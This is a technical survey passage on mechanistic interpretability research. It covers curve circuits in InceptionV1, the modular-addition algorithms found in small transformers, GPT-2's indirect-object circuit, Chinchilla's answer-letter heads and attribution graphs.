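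But the symmetry is only approximate. One member of a family may have slightly different connections, and treating it as a copy would hide the difference. Finding the families can also take a lot of work.

Olah and colleagues tested their understanding of these families by training another network in which half the neurons had 16 rotated copies by design. It developed curve, fur and boundary detectors like those in InceptionV1. They regard this as a successful prediction, but they identified the matching features by eye. The network also classified photographs very badly because they had not tuned it.

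### What the handmade circuit reproduced

*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. The program's author relied on the group's understanding of the algorithm and did not copy weights from InceptionV1. The program set about 50,000 parameters, and repetition helps explain how a short program could produce so many.

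Cammarata and colleagues tested the handmade and original detectors on the same drawn curves. The handmade neurons' responses approximated those of the originals across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that the algorithm they had read from the weights is enough to detect curves. It is weaker evidence that they had found everything InceptionV1 does to detect them, because a network with different connections could respond similarly to simple drawings.

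The handmade circuit lacked the original's ability to handle different colours and textures. InceptionV1 has connections that help with this. Some of its line detectors respond more when the two sides of a line have different colours, and less when the colour changes along the line. Parallel lines also seem to inhibit these detectors slightly, which helps distinguish a single line from a repeating texture. Clean drawings barely test how detectors handle colour and texture, so the handmade ones would probably match the originals less well on photographs.

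Despite this shortfall, the researchers may still have understood how the network handles texture. *Curve Circuits* credits Cammarata with studying how shape neurons gradually incorporate information about texture and appearance, but the handmade circuit is not evidence that this part of their account is right.

A more demanding test would replace the original neurons in InceptionV1 with the handmade ones. In a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah said that researchers can replace the part of a network they have understood with handwritten weights. He gave no figures for how well the resulting network works.

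Such a test would need a control, because removing ten neurons from a large network might barely affect its accuracy. A small loss after the replacement would then not prove much. It would be better to measure how much accuracy the network loses without the original neurons, and then how much of that loss the handmade ones recover.

The group also tried using InceptionV1's own curve neurons to trace curves in photographs. They did not compare the results in detail with standard curve-tracing programs, which they thought would probably do better. The handmade circuit is therefore more useful as a test of understanding than as a practical tool.

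### The missing curve detectors

The 2020 study found two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations the ten neurons cover. The researchers thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two different orientations, helped fill these gaps.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for the missing detectors with sparse autoencoders, which can find features spread across several neurons. She trained them on InceptionV1's activations for ImageNet photographs, sampling ten positions in each image and favouring positions with strong activations. For module 3b, she used only the branch with 5×5 convolutions, where most of the curve neurons are, and gave the autoencoder eight times as many dictionary entries as the branch has neurons.

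Gorton then repeated the earlier tests with drawn curves. Some of the autoencoder's features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves in several of the orientations that had no neuron of their own. The network therefore represented these curves with combinations of neurons that nobody would have identified as curve detectors by looking at each neuron alone.

She also examined one of the double curve neurons. The autoencoder divided it mainly into three features, two for single curves and one that still responded to both. She suspected the third was an error, so she trained two more autoencoders with heavier penalties for using many features. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. This supports her suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the penalty favours some ways of dividing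 up a neuron over others.

Gorton calls her paper a very early report. She presents examples instead of a systematic survey, and does not trace how earlier layers build the new features. Even so, the paper matters for the handmade circuit, because the group had studied the ten neurons more thoroughly than almost any others in the network, and those ten were not the whole family. A complete reconstruction of curve detection in 3b would also have to include the features that share neurons with something else.

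Her results also suggest that the autoencoder could reduce the human work. Studying neurons one by one had revealed the gaps but not the features that filled them, and the autoencoder found candidates for those features automatically. A person still has to check what each candidate represents and, to rebuild it, work out how the network computes it.

### From ten neurons to ten thousand

The ten curve detectors make up about 0.1% of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons. The handmade circuit also includes hundreds of neurons in earlier layers, but its 50,000 parameters are less than 1% of the full network's.

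Olah's figures from 2020 are more encouraging. He estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of the neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons. But the standard of understanding was much lower than for the curve detectors, since the group had spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons in those layers.

The researchers expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months. At ten neurons a month, the whole network would take more than 80 years. The researchers reply that they understood the basics of the curve neurons at first glance, and that most families would not need such detailed study. This is reasonable for a rough map of the network, but a reconstruction needs the details, and Gorton's results show that researchers can miss some features even after months of study.

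Olah and colleagues also found fewer rotated copies of neurons in the middle layers than in earlier ones, and more pairs that mirror each other. This makes sense because ordinary objects in photographs usually appear upright but can face either way. InceptionV1 has mirrored detectors for dogs' snouts and for a person standing beside an animal. Understanding one neuron in a pair saves at most half the work of understanding both.

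One circuit of this kind recognises dogs' heads. Across several layers, one pathway detects heads facing left, another detects heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. A later neuron responds to either. Olah reports that removing a detector for a right-facing head and neck made the network misclassify animals facing right. This confirmed a prediction about a more complex circuit, although removing a detector takes less knowledge than rebuilding one by hand.

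Some later features have no obvious geometric symmetry to exploit. The car neuron in 4c depends on windows above wheels, so a version rotated by 90 degrees would rarely be useful. Olah and colleagues also found variants of a dog detector for long and short snouts, but no simple rotation turns one into the other. A neuron that responds to both cat faces and cars has no obvious symmetry either, nor do CLIP's neurons for Spider-Man and finance. A person would have to learn more of these neurons' connections separately.

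Researchers might avoid some of this work if different networks learn the same features and connect them in the same way, because they could reuse an explanation from one network to understand another. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet as well as in InceptionV1. In 2020, they called their evidence for such similarities anecdotal, and it came mainly from simple features in early layers.

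Olah accepted in the 80,000 Hours interview that scale was the main weakness of this approach. The largest language models then had hundreds of billions of parameters, which is millions of times as many as the handmade circuit. He gave several reasons for optimism:

- Larger models might be easier to understand in some ways.
- Recurring patterns like rotation could reduce the work by a factor of ten or more.
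- Society might pay for a great deal of human labour if the stakes were high enough.
- Researchers might find larger structures that they can understand without studying every neuron.

The evidence for the first of these is mixed at best. Colin and Goetschalckx found no correlation between how well vision transformers performed and how interpretable their features were, but they did not test whether any of the circuits were easier to rebuild. The second has worked for curves, but the saving depends on how much repetition a network contains. It is not clear what would correspond to rotation in a language model, whose input is a sequence of words.

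Two years later, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) emphasized superposition more than size. Olah said that transformers have much more superposition than vision models, and that unless researchers understand it, a network could always behave in ways they had not foreseen. Having a larger team examine more neurons would not by itself solve this problem, because neurons would still be the wrong units.

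## Modular addition, a network understood almost completely

The handmade curve circuit covered less than 1% of InceptionV1. The other reverse-engineering result on Casper's list covers almost all of a network, but that network can only add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. With a modulus of 12, as on a clock face, 10 + 3 gives 1.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on this task with a modulus of 113. It has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. Its input is three tokens, "a b =", and it produces a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. There are only 12,769 possible inputs, so the researchers could train the network on 30% of them and test it on all the rest.

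### Memorising first, generalising much later

The network soon got every training example right but did badly on the test examples. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Power and colleagues had reported this pattern, called grokking, in 2022.

Grokking seems to depend on how much weight a network needs to memorise its examples compared with learning a rule. Memorising takes more weight as the number of examples grows, while a rule takes the same weight for any number. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda, 2022) suggests that grokking occurs when there are just enough examples for the rule to need slightly less weight than memorising. Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, then slowly moves the network from memorising to the rule.

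Several observations fit this explanation. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar penalty, and with enough data they learned the rule without first memorising. Nanda produced grokking in five-digit addition by training on 700 examples out of about ten billion possible pairs. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues (2023) used a similar account to predict two variants of grokking, which they then observed.

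### Addition as rotation

The network learned to treat each number as an angle. For a modulus P and a whole number k, called the frequency, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 360° × k/P. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and a sum points in the same direction as its remainder after division by P because their angles differ only by full turns.

The network never handles angles directly. Its first step, the embedding, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The attention heads and the MLP combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:

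cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The last step scores each candidate answer c:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is largest when its angle is a whole number of turns, which here happens only when c and a + b differ by a multiple of P.

Take 2 + 4 with a modulus of 5 and k = 1, so that w is 72°. The embedding gives a cosine of −0.809 and a sine of 0.588 for the number 2, and 0.309 and −0.951 for the number 4. The identities combine these into 0.309 and 0.951, the cosine and sine of 72°, which is the angle for 1. The scores are:

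| Candidate | Angle, 72° × (6 − c) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 432° | 0.309 |
| 1 | 360° | 1 |
| 2 | 288° | 0.309 |
| 3 | 216° | −0.809 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.809 |

Multiplying the sines and cosines is the hard part, because most of what a network does is add. An attention head can multiply, since it scales the information it moves by an attention weight that also depends on the input. The MLP neurons can approximate a product as well. Nanda found that setting negative values of 0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb) to zero gives roughly

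0.71 + 0.695 cos(wa) + 0.695 cos(wb) + 0.43 cos(wa) cos(wb)

The last term is one of the products the algorithm needs, and later weights can cancel the others.

### Why the network uses several frequencies

One frequency separates the answers well when the modulus is 5, but badly when it is 113. With 113 points on the circle, neighboring points are so close together that two wrong answers always score 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. To give the right answer a logit 10 higher than theirs, the network would have to multiply the scores by about 6,500, and weight decay discourages such large weights.

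Changing k only changes which wrong answers score close to the right one. Adding the scores from several frequencies helps, because a wrong answer that scores well at one frequency usually scores badly at another. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies, which they call its key frequencies. The table shows the scores of candidates at several distances from the right answer, with all five frequencies weighted equally for simplicity.

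| Distance | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

At frequency k = 14, an answer wrong by 8 is almost impossible to distinguish from the right one. Summed over all five frequencies, the right answer scores 3.6 higher.

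### Checking the algorithm against the network

Nanda and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to find this algorithm. A list of 113 numbers could contain waves of 56 frequencies, but only six were substantial in the embedding, and five of those mattered later in the network. The weights connecting the MLP to the logits consisted almost entirely of a sine and a cosine for each of those five.

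The researchers also checked the activations. For each of these ten waves, they added up the MLP's activations using the corresponding weights. The function the algorithm requires, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)), explained 93% to 98% of the variation in each total. Of the 512 neurons, 433 were each well described by a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency.

A network can contain a regular pattern without depending on it, so the researchers also replaced or removed parts of the computation. The table shows the loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer, averaged over inputs. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.7.

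| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the logits with a sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP's activations | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Some of the replacements improved the loss, which suggests that what they left out was mostly noise, but the improvements are tiny. The last row is more informative, because the network did worse than guessing without the ten directions. The replacement test is also stricter than the published comparison of the handmade curve detectors with the originals, since here the formulas had to work inside the original network.

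Four more networks trained from different starting points each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from network to network. Removing the key frequencies made performance worse than guessing, as before, and removing all the others improved it.

The account still has gaps. Nanda did not know why the embedding contains a sixth frequency that the neurons don't use, or the purpose of a group of neurons that are active for every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) makes the more serious objection that Nanda and colleagues described what the MLP outputs but did not explain how it computes those outputs.

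### Measures that rise before test accuracy does

Knowing the final algorithm let the researchers look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when they keep only the key frequencies in the logits. It falls as the algorithm starts to work.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training data when they remove the key frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on the algorithm instead of memorised answers.

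During the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples and did not use the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although test loss hardly changed. The algorithm was already forming, but the memorised solution still interfered with the network's answers to new examples. Between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, the weights shrank sharply, the memorised solution disappeared and test accuracy jumped.

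The sudden improvement was therefore the end of a gradual change. However, the researchers chose the frequencies to track by looking at the finished network. They mention a version of excluded loss that avoids this by trying all 56 frequencies, but it still requires knowing that the algorithm uses waves. They also could not predict when the improvement would come.

Later work suggests that much of the algorithm is present even earlier. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied MLPs trained with so many wrong labels that they never generalised and scored 0.40%. The researchers measured the positions of the waves in the weights and used those positions to build idealised networks, which scored 95.8%. Part of that score comes from the researchers' knowledge of what the waves should look like, but the positions came from networks that appeared to have learned nothing general.

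*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) offers an account of the whole process by which training finds waves in two-layer networks, including how weight decay gradually removes the unneeded frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work had not fully explained why training finds waves, because showing that waves can represent modular addition does not show that training must discover them.

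### The same circle, a different algorithm

A small change to the network can produce a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer used the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. They trained another with its attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. Its embeddings also formed circles, but it used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

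The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. For all pairs with the same answer, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line a midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which MLP neurons produce easily, and no multiplication of the two inputs. The score becomes

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

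The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which depends on how far apart the two numbers are. The second is the Clock's score. With a modulus of 5, the sums 3 + 3, 0 + 1 and 2 + 4 all give 1. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 in each case, whereas the Pizza algorithm gives it 1, 0.809 and 0.309.

If two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is at the centre and gives no information. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 would look the same. The network makes up for this by using several circles. With only one circle, it was right for 32.8% of pairs, and with three it was right for 91.4%.

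Zhong and colleagues used several tests to tell the algorithms apart. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits from one circle of the fixed-attention network, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. That network's logits also responded almost identically to small changes in either number's embedding, as they should if they depend only on the midpoint of the two embeddings. In the standard network, the two responses often differed.

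The researchers then varied how freely the attention could depend on the input. Networks with more of this freedom tended to use the Clock algorithm and those with less the Pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed more freedom to end up with the Clock.

Many networks used neither algorithm in its pure form. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed a strict test for circles. Some embeddings formed lines or three-dimensional curves instead, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

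Finding circles in the embedding is therefore not enough to identify the algorithm. The results also give researchers less reason to hope that they can reuse an explanation of one network's computation in others, since the explanation did not carry over even between nearly identical networks doing the same task.

### A dispute over permutations

In the Clock and Pizza case, researchers found different algorithms in different networks. In another case, they disagreed about which algorithm the same kind of network used. The task was to combine two permutations, such as two ways of shuffling five cards, into the single permutation with the same effect.

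*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a more general version of the rotation algorithm, in which the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the matrices for a and b, and compares the result with the matrix for each candidate answer. Rotations are the simplest case. The paper's formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the logits for modular addition, but only 59% in one network trained on permutations of five items.

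In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the set-up and found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a permutation is even or odd. They argue that its neurons track sets of permutations called cosets, such as all the shuffles that move the top card to the bottom.

Suppose a neuron tracks whether two shuffles together move the top card to the bottom. The first shuffle moves the top card to some place, and the second moves the card from some place to the bottom. The combined shuffle moves the top card to the bottom only if these places are the same. The neuron gives the five possible places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the first shuffle, and the opposite values for the second. The two values add up to zero exactly when the places match. With 25 such tests, one for each pair of starting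 and finishing places, the network can identify any shuffle of five cards.

A neuron also outputs zero for negative sums, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to tell them apart from a match. Together, the two neurons give the absolute value of the sum. Stander and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would still work if every neuron output an absolute value. With this change, accuracy across 128 networks was 100% and the loss fell from about 0.000002 to almost zero. As predicted, reversing the signs for both permutations did not hurt performance, while reversing them for only one reduced accuracy to zero.

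They found that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. For instance, the logits resemble the output of the matrix formula, but Stander and colleagues prove that they would look similar if the network were counting shared cosets. The absolute-value test is better evidence because there is no reason to expect its result under the matrix account.

The dispute is a warning for work on larger networks. Careful researchers drew different conclusions from much the same evidence, even though these networks had a single hidden layer, the researchers could test every input, and mathematicians already understood the task thoroughly.

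### Testing an explanation with a proof

One way to explain a small network is to list its output for every input, but a complete list is as long as the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A good explanation should be shorter and still account for what the network does. *Modular addition without black-boxes* criticises Zhong and colleagues' analysis of the MLP on these grounds.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured the quality of an explanation by using it to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some figure. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, which needs less computation, or a higher guaranteed accuracy. The proof must assume the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so a researcher can't ignore an inconvenient part of the network.

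They tested this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In these networks, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so the largest receives most of the attention. The attention head then copies whatever it attends to. The table compares three of their 102 proof strategies.

| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
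|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Treat the network's paths separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use how attention and copying work | 70.2% | 2 million |

Dividing the network into paths made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guaranteed accuracy by less than five points. Using the fuller explanation made the proof another 16 times shorter but lowered the guarantee by a further 25 points. The network's actual accuracy did not change. The guarantee fell because the explanation was not completely faithful, so the proof had to cover the worst case, in which all the small leftover terms combined in the most harmful way.

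The method's main weakness is that worst-case errors can grow quickly from one component to the next, as Gross and colleagues found, even when the actual errors are small. A large network has many more components, so a nearly correct explanation could still give almost no guarantee. A weak guarantee could therefore come from a poor explanation or just from noise that happened to add up.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they measure an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together, and can test explanations found by any method. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also applied them to networks trained on tasks such as combining permutations, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). Proofs would show how much of a network's performance each explanation accounts for, but they would not settle every dispute, because two different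 explanations could give similar guarantees.

### From remainders to language models

The modular addition network has no practical use, because one line of ordinary code does the same job. In his review of the 2022 post, Nanda says its main achievement was to prove that reverse engineering a trained network is possible. He says people pay too much attention to the algorithm itself, and he admits that he picked a problem where interpretability was "unusually easy".

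The techniques carry over to language models better than the results do. A researcher can look for waves in a language model's representation of numbers, remove them and measure whether its arithmetic gets worse. The account of grokking also suggests that a network might develop other abilities gradually on the inside before they suddenly appear. Nanda speculates that a large model's smooth improvement is the sum of many small jumps, one for each circuit, though he calls this part of his explanation highly incomplete.

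The conditions that made the work possible are harder to reproduce. Modular addition has a known right answer for every input, and the Fourier transform suits the task perfectly. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks, that their own analysis took a lot of manual work, and that their progress measures apply to only one task. They think scaling up will require automation and measures that work for any task.

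Researchers have not agreed on one algorithm for how full language models add. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) cites both *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), and *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which attributes the models' arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics" in its subtitle. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that the models work digit by digit, so "modular" in its title does not refer to remainders. *All for One* (2025) reports that the calculation happens at the last token, using information moved there from the other tokens.

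These claims may be compatible, because a large model could use several methods at once, and even the Pizza networks ran several copies of their algorithm in parallel. The form of the question could also matter. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) examines whether the same neurons are involved when a sum appears in symbols, words or code. That question didn't arise for the small network, because every sum it received had the same form.

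## Circuits in language models, from GPT-2 to attribution graphs

Researchers cannot test a language model on every possible input, as they could with the modular addition network. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) therefore chose one narrow task and tried to explain end to end how GPT-2 small, a 117-million-parameter model, performs it.

In a typical example, the model has to predict the word that follows "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", because John is the one giving. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

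### How GPT-2 small picks the name

One way to solve the task is to list the names, cross out any name that appears twice and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this, using attention heads. A head computes a query vector for the token that receives information and a key vector for each token that could supply it. The larger the dot product of query and key, the more attention the head pays to that token. In the example, the steps are:

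1. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and write down its position, which marks the name as a repeat. Induction Heads, which usually help to continue repeated sequences, supply the same signal by another route.
2. At the last word, "to", S-Inhibition Heads (S stands for subject) attend to the second "John" and copy this signal. It changes the queries of the next group of heads, so that they attend less to "John".
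3. Name Mover Heads, also at "to", attend to the remaining name and raise its logit.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the answer, using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the replacement affect only one later component, such as the logits or another head's query. If the difference between the two names' logits fell sharply, that path mattered.

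They also tested what the three Name Mover Heads do by passing a name through their weights. The same name was among the five strongest outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The full circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups. One group lowers the logit of the right name, the opposite of what the Name Mover Heads do. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident and so reduces the penalty for its mistakes. The account leaves out the MLPs, although GPT-2 small could not do the task when the researchers removed every MLP after the first layer's.

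### Faithful but incomplete

To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps information about grammar but not about which name is repeated. The circuit's logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, or 87% of the model's performance by this measure of faithfulness.

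A circuit can score well on this test with important parts missing. When the researchers removed all three Name Mover Heads from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because Backup Name Mover Heads, which do not normally move the name to the output, took over. A smaller circuit that left out these backup heads and the heads that lower the right name's logit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. But anyone relying on the smaller circuit would wrongly predict that the model fails without its Name Mover Heads.

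Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They remove the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compare the average logit differences F:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit is complete, this gap is small for every K. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could try only some of them. Random sets and whole groups of heads produced small gaps. But when the researchers built K one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what most of them had in common.

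The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the circuit works by detecting repeated names, repeating the right name as well should confuse it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence about Mary having a good day, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They admit, however, that someone could have found the attack without knowing about the circuit.

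### Multiple choice in a model 600 times as large

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) applied similar methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many school and professional subjects. To answer one, a model has to work out which answer is right and then output its letter, and the researchers studied only the second step.

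This step is a good test of scaling because smaller models can't do it. When it had to give a letter, a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters was right 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, while the largest version was right 68% of the time.

The components that write the answer were fairly easy to find. Each head and MLP adds its output to the same final vector, so researchers can calculate how much each one directly raises the logit of the right letter. Of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, 32 heads and 13 MLPs supplied 80% of the total positive contribution. When the researchers copied the outputs of these 45 components from one question into a run on another, Chinchilla mostly gave the letter that was right for the first question.

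The most interesting of the 45 are what Lieberum and colleagues call Correct Letter heads, which attend from the final token to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. Tokens receive information only from earlier ones, so the token for "B" can't contain anything about the answer that follows it. Heads in earlier layers first bring information about the right answer to the final token, which helps the Correct Letter heads select the letter.

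It was harder to say what these heads represent. The researchers could compress the heads' queries and keys into three dimensions without making the heads worse at choosing among A, B, C and D. In that space, the keys for the four letters were at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries for each correct answer pointed towards the matching corner. The natural interpretation is that a query represents something like "third item in the list" and the key for C matches it.

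This explanation seems incomplete, because the heads work less well with other labels. When the researchers replaced A to D with random capital letters, such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only between a third and a half of the loss. So the feature seems to depend partly on position in the list and partly on the particular letters. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing.

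Lieberum and colleagues summarised the heads' operation in a few lines of pseudocode, but they say its terms, such as "item number", are only approximately correct. They expect the omitted details to matter for odd inputs, such as a question with the labels 1, 2, C and D. They also could not explain why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, and they did not find most of the earlier part of the circuit.

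Size was therefore not much of an obstacle to finding the components, at least at the end of the circuit. The researchers made less progress in understanding what information the components use, and they describe the manual work as very labour-intensive.

### Building a graph for one prompt

Both studies treated whole heads and MLPs as single parts, although one head or MLP can do many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used much smaller parts. Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps a model takes from one prompt to one output.

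The first step is to train a replacement for the model's MLPs, called a cross-layer transcoder. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, a feature in one layer can contribute to the outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for the third layer, for example, is

ŷ₃ = W₁₃a₁ + W₂₃a₂ + W₃₃a₃

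where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the feature activations in the first three layers, and training sets the matrices W.

Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders with up to 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku and up to 10 million for a smaller, 18-layer model. When the smaller model's largest transcoder replaced its MLPs, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted with at least 80% confidence, so it was harder than ordinary text. Even so, a replacement that often predicts a different token is a poor basis for explaining the original model.

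The researchers therefore correct the replacement network separately for each prompt. Wherever its output differs from the original MLP's, they add the difference as an error term. They also freeze the attention weights at their values in the original model. The corrected network gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt, but it may compute that output differently.

With attention frozen, each feature affects the input of later features linearly. The strength of the arrow from a feature s to a feature t is the activation of s multiplied by the weight between them:

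A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The values on the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. In an invented example, one feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to the target, another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.25, and an error term adds 0.4. The target's input is 1.5 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4. A reader can trace the first two contributions further back through the graph, but error terms have no incoming arrows, so the 0.4 stays unexplained.

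The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically makes the number of nodes ten times smaller, with a 20% drop in the share of behaviour explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows may remain. A person then sorts features that seem to play the same role into groups, often called supernodes, and labels each one.

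### How Claude's makers traced an acronym

In one published example, the 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organisation is invented, so the model probably did not memorise its acronym.

After grouping, the graph has three main paths. Features for the word "Digital" activate features that promote a D at the start of the next token. Features for "Analytics" do the same for an A in the middle, and features for "Group" do the same for a G at the end. All three paths lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole and raise its logit. Other features respond to being inside an acronym and to the N already there, which helps explain why the model does not repeat it.

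The word "National" has almost no effect in this graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where the heads attend, which the graph cannot show because the method freezes attention. The graph shows what information passes from "Digital" to the end of the prompt, but not why the heads attended to "Digital". This omission is serious for some tasks, such as the one performed by GPT-2 small's name circuit. The S-Inhibition Heads in that circuit work by changing where other heads attend, so an attribution graph would miss one of the three main steps.

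The researchers check a graph by changing a feature in the original model and seeing whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. The changes were generally in the predicted direction, with some deviations. The Anthropic team reports getting satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it tried, though it found this hard to quantify, and it chose its published examples from these successes.

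In May 2025, Anthropic released tools that let other researchers make attribution graphs for models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website for sharing features and graphs, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### Automating the grouping

Grouping and labelling one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026), Patel, Zhang and Hu had GPT-5 mini do this work for about 5 to 60 cents a graph. The model first describes each feature from the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. It then groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or removes groups.

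The main test used 100 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier manual studies had found that several models answer this question in two steps, first retrieving Texas and then its capital, Austin. The automatic method found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of 100 graphs made from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It missed features that were present in two of the other graphs, and the third contained none.

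GPT-5 mini could have guessed from the question alone that there should be a "Texas" group, so Patel and colleagues tested the groups by changing their features while Gemma was running. Switching the features off made the right answer less likely, and doubling their strength made it more likely, so the groups affected the answer.

Famous circuits are a risky test for automated methods, because a language model that seems to rediscover one may just be recalling published work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a response in which GPT-5 describes the name circuit in GPT-2 small, lists its main kinds of heads and refers to published work on it.

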